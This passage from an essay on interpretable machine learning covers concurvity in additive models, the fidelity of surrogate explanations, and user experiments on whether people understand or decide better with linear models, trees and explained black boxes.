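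Additive models have a serious problem, called concurvity, when a sum of curves on other features can approximate the curve on one feature. The model can then shift part of that feature's effect to the others with almost no change in its predictions. In a simulation that Zhang and colleagues use, the outcome depends directly on features 1, 5 and 6, but feature 5 is roughly the square of feature 3. An additive model with the correct three features had a typical error of 0.528, of which random noise alone accounts for 0.5. Replacing feature 5 with feature 3 raised the error only to 0.539, but a scientist would draw different conclusions from the two models about what drives the outcome.

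One proposed remedy penalises correlation between the curves' contributions during training. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two strongly correlated features and found that the contributions became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly. If two features are identical, the penalty makes the model use only one of them, chosen arbitrarily.

The ambiguity matters most for sensitive features. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained several kinds of additive model on the Florida data behind the COMPAS debate. Three of them had similar accuracy, but two showed a clear effect of race and the third showed almost none. Length of stay greatly increased the predicted risk in one of the three and made no difference in another.

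The model with almost no race effect was a variant of the EBM. It always picks the feature that reduces the error most, instead of taking the features in rotation, so stronger features can absorb the effect of race. A court that read only the variant's curves might wrongly conclude that the data contained no racial pattern.

Chang and colleagues also found that the variant's prediction loss was 0.5% higher than the standard EBM's overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. Only 31 defendants were Asian, and the loss was 2.3% lower for the 11 Native American defendants, so this is weak evidence of harm to minorities.

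Suppressors also affect additive models. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the Haufe correction to curves by measuring how each curve's contribution varies with the model's whole output. In data on deaths in intensive care, the paper identifies three features about which an ordinary plot of the curves would mislead a reader. One has a curve but no relation to mortality. The model uses another in the opposite direction to that feature's own association with death. The third is related to mortality by itself, but the model doesn't use it.

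### Surrogates and fidelity

People also use surrogates to explain black boxes. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it makes the same prediction as the black box. Goethals and colleagues measured accuracy, which compares a surrogate's predictions with true outcomes.

Rudin objects that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten. She argues that if people can't know whether an explanation is correct, they can't trust the explanation or the black box. An average fidelity score also doesn't show which cases the explanation gets wrong. If a black box rejects 10% of loan applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has 90% fidelity but is wrong about every rejected applicant, and those applicants are the most likely to want an explanation.

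A defender of surrogates can reply that these errors are easy to measure. A lender can run both models on any number of applicants without waiting to learn who repays, and can report fidelity separately for approvals and rejections. It can also compare the two predictions for each applicant and withhold the explanation when they differ. Lipton accepts that an explanation produced afterwards can be useful without revealing how a model works, provided researchers state its purpose and show that it serves it. He also warns that explanations designed to satisfy people may be plausible but misleading.

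Rudin also objects that a surrogate can make the same prediction as a black box for a different reason, which measuring agreement doesn't reveal. In her example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a score that doesn't use it. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A lender with full access to its black box can investigate further by changing one feature at a time and observing the output, but outsiders who have only a secret model's scores can't.

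Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity has the suppressor problem. In the sensor example, LIME's surrogate would recover the weights (1, −1). *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that common explanation methods share this weakness. A linear model used directly shares it too, but has no fidelity problem because its weights are the ones used to compute its predictions.

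### Which defences meet which objections

Modellers have several ways to make simple models less misleading, and each works against only some of these problems.

| Defence | Too many weights | Suppressors | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Solves | Doesn't solve | Can make worse |
| Sign constraints | Doesn't solve | Sometimes removes | Partly solves |
| Reporting many good models | Adds to the reading | Doesn't solve | Reveals |
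| Reporting patterns beside weights | Adds to the reading | Reveals | Partly reveals |

Sparsity shortens the list of features a person has to investigate, but it doesn't remove useful suppressors. In the sensor example, x₂ raises accuracy by 16 percentage points, far more than Ustun and Rudin's threshold of one. Sparsity can also hide a correlated feature, as in the additive model that showed almost no effect of race. A weight of zero therefore doesn't mean that a feature is unrelated to the outcome.

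Sign constraints let a feature move the score in only one direction. For instance, a lender could require that missed payments never raise an applicant's score. With identical income records, a ban on negative weights rules out the weights (0.10, −0.06) but allows any split between (0.04, 0) and (0, 0.04). In the sensor example, the same ban removes x₂ from the model and cuts accuracy from 100% to 84%. But if the second sensor recorded −d instead of d, the perfect rule would be x₁ + x₂, and the constraint would keep the suppressor in the model. The modeller must also know the right direction beforehand.

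Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several good models, drawn from the Rashomon set, instead of one. This addresses the ambiguity between correlated features. If the weight on tax-return income ranges from 0 to 0.04 across good models, experts learn that the data can't determine that weight. But the method can't reveal that a feature is a suppressor if every good model needs it. In the sensor example, every rule of the form x₁ − kx₂ that is at least 99% accurate has a k between 0.57 and 1.43, so x₂ would appear important in all the good models.

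Reporting each feature's pattern beside its weight lets readers spot x₂, which has a weight of −1 but a pattern of 0. For vaccination, the weight and the pattern would have opposite signs, which would alert readers that another feature is involved. An expert would still have to recognise that the feature is age.

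## Experiments on whether people understand simple models better

Most of the comparisons so far judge readability by a model's form or size. Some researchers have instead tested what people can do with the models. Participants might predict a model's output, name its most important feature, decide when to rely on its predictions, or rate how clear it seems. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

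### Bell and colleagues' two surveys

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared interpretable and black-box models on two public policy problems. In the education problem, a model predicts which Portuguese students will fail their final year, so that a school can offer tutoring to a quarter of them. In the housing problem, it predicts which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors can inspect a quarter of them.

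The study included 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property rental and leasing, with 160 from each group in the analysis. Each person saw one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression with a threshold) and one black box (a random forest), in random order. The random forest was shown either alone or with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a single prediction.

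For each model, participants first read a profile of a student or house and predicted how the model would classify it. They then saw another profile with the model's output and named the feature most important to the model overall. Finally, they rated how well they understood the system and how confusing it was. The table gives p-values for the difference between the interpretable models and the black boxes.

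| Measure | Education | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| Naming the top feature | 0.087 | 0.108 |
| Feeling of understanding | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| Confusion | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

Performance did not differ significantly between the two classes of model, but participants found the interpretable models more confusing in both surveys. In the housing survey, they also felt they understood these models less well. Bell and colleagues write in their discussion that none of the four measures differed, but their results for confusion contradict this.

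In the education survey, 147 of 160 people named the right feature with a black box and 137 with an interpretable model. The difference was not significant, but that doesn't show that the models were equally easy to understand. The 95% interval runs from about zero to 13 percentage points in favour of the black boxes, so the result counts against a large advantage for interpretable models on this task but is consistent with a moderate disadvantage.

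The four displays also differed in ways that the averages don't reflect. The table below shows the education results, where people count as confused if they scored at least 4 out of 5 on the confusion scale.

| Model shown | Confused | Named the right feature |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest alone | 20% | 87% |
| Random forest with SHAP | 38% | 96% |
| Decision tree | 27% | 78% |
| Linear regression | 53% | 94% |

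More than half of the people who saw the linear formula found it confusing, but almost all of them could name its top feature. On the housing data, people predicted the output significantly better with the tree than with the linear formula. They also did better with the tree than with the forest alone, so the black box wasn't always easy to predict.

The tree misled people in a different way. Many of them picked the feature in its first question, or one at the end of a branch, although the survey had identified the most important features. In the housing survey, 30 of the 76 people who saw the tree chose the size of the living area, 24 the size above ground and 20 the grade of the house. With the linear formula, 71 of 84 people chose the grade.

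On both problems, the best black box was only slightly more accurate than the best interpretable model (89% versus 88%). Bell and colleagues also measured precision among the top 25%, the share of flagged cases that really belonged to the class of interest. In education, this was 0.77 for both kinds of model, but in housing it was 0.85 for the best black box and 0.78 for the best interpretable model.

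That seven-point gap is weak evidence about the models in the survey, because the 0.85 belongs to XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, while participants saw the random forest, which had a precision of 0.78. The gap may also be too large. XGBoost and the random forest both found 77% of the expensive houses. If two models find the same share, the one with higher precision must flag fewer houses in total, so either XGBoost flagged fewer or one of the figures is wrong.

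### Weak points of the surveys

Every display listed the features in order of overall importance, with darker shading for the more important ones, so participants could answer the second question by reading the top of the list. The forest's display contained only this list, whereas the tree and the linear formula gave participants more places to look for an answer. Showing less information about the black-box forest probably improved its results on this question.

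The question's wording was also ambiguous. Participants saw one student or house but had to name the most important feature for the model as a whole. Bell and colleagues report that some people answered for the individual case instead, so the scores are probably too low.

A more basic problem with the first question is that nobody could calculate the forest's output from a list of important features, so people who saw only that list must have relied partly on common sense. A teacher would expect a student with poor first-year grades to fail, and that guess would be correct whenever the model also predicted failure. The question therefore doesn't test whether people would notice a model that behaves strangely, as the pneumonia models did with asthma.

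The sessions were also short. Participants spent about nine minutes on average on the education questions and ten on the housing questions, and answered each question once per model. A school administrator might use the same model for years and learn to read its formula. Bell and colleagues add that nothing was at stake for the participants, since the teachers had no connection to a real student.

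They conclude that people can understand what a system does without knowing how it works, as with a television. This fairly describes their first task. But unlike a television viewer, who can see at once when the picture is wrong, a lender may wait years to learn that a loan decision was wrong.

### Showing and hiding a linear model's weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) isolated the effect of the display more carefully. In four pre-registered experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. The model predicts a price rather than a class, but it uses a weighted sum of the inputs, as a linear classifier does.

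In the main design, the model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its weights or didn't. The predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same in all four versions for nearly every apartment. The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, this gives $840,000. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

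People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001). This supports the usual claim that people can simulate a small linear model. But on ordinary apartments, this group's own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights (p = 0.5). The model was more accurate than the participants on these apartments, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

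The experiments also included apartments that the model overpriced. For one with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the model predicted $1,516,000, of which $1,050,000 came from the bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), even though the weights could have helped them notice the problem. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's prediction.

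| Experiment | People | Change to the design | Effect of visible weights on correcting the three-bathroom apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, no significant difference with it |

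Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, because a sentence pointing out the odd combination removed the harm. The first two experiments may also have involved anchoring. People who could see the weights correctly guessed the model's high prediction, and that guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate.

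The third experiment used another measure of how far people follow advice, called the weight of advice. If someone first estimates $600,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $800,000, the weight of advice is 200,000/400,000, or 0.5. The weight of advice didn't differ significantly between the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature model with hidden weights (p = 0.205).

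In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature model with visible weights were the least able to guess its predictions, departed furthest from them and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The model's size may not be the only reason. It also had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, to offset the correlated number of bedrooms, and a reader could easily take that for a mistake.

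The black box was the same linear model with its weights hidden, so the experiments don't compare a linear model with a kernel machine or a forest. They show that letting people see the weights can make some of their decisions worse, even when the model and its predictions stay the same. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that results may differ for experts, other models and classification tasks.

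### The same model in different forms

People can make different decisions with two versions of the same model, even when both are readable. Suppose a lender rejects applicants who have at least two of three warning signs, A, B and C. The lender can write this as a score, A + B + C, with a threshold of two, or as the equivalent rule "A and B, or A and C, or B and C".

In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman gave people the same model in two forms, a score with whole-number weights and a set of rules. People relied more on the score but made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the whole numbers with fractions, which made the score look more complex, people behaved much as they did with the rules. Whole-number weights may therefore lead people to trust a model more than it deserves.

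Logistic regression has a further difficulty, because it converts the score into a probability along an S-shaped curve, so the same weight can change the predicted risk by different amounts. Raising the score from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 3 to 4 increases it only from 95% to 98%. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) describes a test in which 36 participants saw the weights of a small logistic model and of a linearised version, then predicted how each output would change when one input changed. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage for the linearised model, which was only slightly less accurate on credit data.

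People also find some uses of a model harder than others. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), 340 people saw predictions about wine quality and whether mushrooms were edible, explained with weights, rules or both. They were less accurate when reasoning backwards from a desired output than when predicting the output from the inputs. Rejected borrowers need to reason backwards to work out what would get them approved.

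A more correct explanation doesn't necessarily help people predict a model's decisions better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested 200 people on an artificial classification task where common sense couldn't help them. They predicted a simulated AI's decisions less well with explanations that were 70% correct than with fully correct ones, but there was no conclusive difference between 85% and 100%. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants scored well above chance. So although a linear model's weights are a perfectly faithful explanation of its score, people may not be able to use them.

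There is some evidence that a simple decision boundary helps people understand a model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, describes a study of 25 people that recommends simpler decision boundaries, fewer irrelevant features and errors that are less random to help people form an accurate picture of an AI system. However, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants more often drew correct conclusions from charts of feature importance and plots of the decision boundary than from a display of the model's structure. A decision boundary is as easy to plot for an RBF machine as for a linear one, provided there are only two features to show.

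### Ratings of how clear a model seems

In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) asked medical students to rate explanations from five types of model on a scale from 1 to 7. One group of 100 students saw predictions of heart disease from a table of 13 features, and another 101 saw predictions of brain tumours from scans. The five types included a linear model and a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, so this is a rare comparison of a linear and a kernel model by their users.

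| Model | Accuracy, heart | Median rating, heart | Accuracy, scans | Median rating, scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4.0 | 44.5% | 3.0 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6.0 | 58.0% | 4.0 |
| RBF support vector machine | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3.0 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5.0 | 66.0% | 4.0 |
| Neural network | 84.4% | 2.0 | 89.5% | 2.0 |

The students rated the linear and kernel models about equally, which contradicts the usual ordering of models by readability. But Herm and colleagues treat both as having a weight for each feature, although an RBF machine has no weights on the original features. The students probably rated the two models similarly because they were displayed similarly. The forest's high rating also depends on the display, because the students didn't see all of its 100 trees. They were rating how clear a tree looks, whereas Breiman objected that a vote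 among a hundred trees is hard to trace.

The accuracy figures for linear regression are also doubtful. On heart disease data with the same number of patients, Kakavand and colleagues found a linear support vector machine slightly more accurate than an RBF one, so a straight boundary is unlikely to explain a 19-point gap. On the scans, linear regression did worse than always predicting "no tumour", which would have been right 55% of the time.

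In a second experiment, Herm and colleagues added different explanations to the neural network's predictions for the scans. The median rating was 2 without an explanation and 6 when the display highlighted the areas that led to the prediction. Showing similar scans with their predictions also received a 6. Both ratings were higher than any unexplained model had received on the scans, so an explained black box can seem clearer to users than a decision tree. However, the students rated only their impressions, and Herm and colleagues chose the explanations without considering whether they described the network correctly.

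A more recent sleep medicine study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), compared a transparent AI assistant with a black-box one. Participants who marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings rated the transparent assistant 9.0 out of 10 for usefulness and the black-box one 7.4. The share who said the assistant had influenced their decisions was 75% with the transparent version and 62.5% with the black box, a difference of one person in eight. One participant described overlooking a leg movement that the AI had correctly marked. This is closer than a rating to evidence of a better decision, but it is a single anecdote.

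In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians accepted advice about blood products more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP values or the result alone. This doesn't show that they prescribed blood more appropriately, because accepting advice helps only when the advice is right.

### What would show that a readable model improves decisions

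The best evidence would come from measuring the final decisions that people make with each kind of model. Suppose a two-class model is right in a share p of cases, people keep a share k of its correct predictions, and they overrule a share c of its mistakes. The share of correct final decisions is then

pk + (1 − p)c

With invented numbers, the result can favour either model:

| Model | Model accuracy (p) | Correct predictions kept (k) | Mistakes overruled (c) | Correct final decisions |
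|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 90% | 97% | 30% | 90.3% |
| Readable model, used the same way | 89% | 97% | 30% | 89.6% |
| Readable model, more mistakes caught | 89% | 97% | 45% | 91.3% |

To make up for an accuracy gap of one percentage point, users of the readable model would have to catch about 36% of its mistakes instead of 30%. For a gap of five points, they would have to catch 52%. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that they would, because seeing the model's weights made people catch less of its error on the most unusual apartments.

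An experiment on whether people understand simple models better should randomly assign people who do the job to work with no model, a black box, an explained black box or a readable model. It should use the most accurate model of each kind. It should also report decisions separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong, because otherwise an explanation that makes people accept every prediction could look useful when the model is usually right. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) sets out part of this design for comparing explanations. It includes a condition with no explanation, measures accuracy, confidence and time, and checks for explanations that raise trust without improving decisions.

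Researchers also need to separate the effect of seeing a model's logic from the effect of being able to adjust its predictions. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), a pre-registered study of 280 people, does this by showing the logic both with and without the option to adjust.

Experiments on whether people catch a model's mistakes must be large, because accurate models make few mistakes. Detecting a rise from 30% to 36% in the share of mistakes caught requires about 960 mistakes per group. If each person judges 20 cases with a 90% accurate model, they see about two mistakes, so each group needs at least 480 people. Researchers could include a higher share of mistakes, but participants might then learn to distrust the model more than they would at work.

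Auditors, who approve a model before anyone uses it, should be tested differently. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their misleading apartments by reading the model's weights, which showed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. An experiment could give auditors a model with a planted fault, such as the asthma pattern, and count how many find it from the weights, from SHAP explanations or from the predictions alone.
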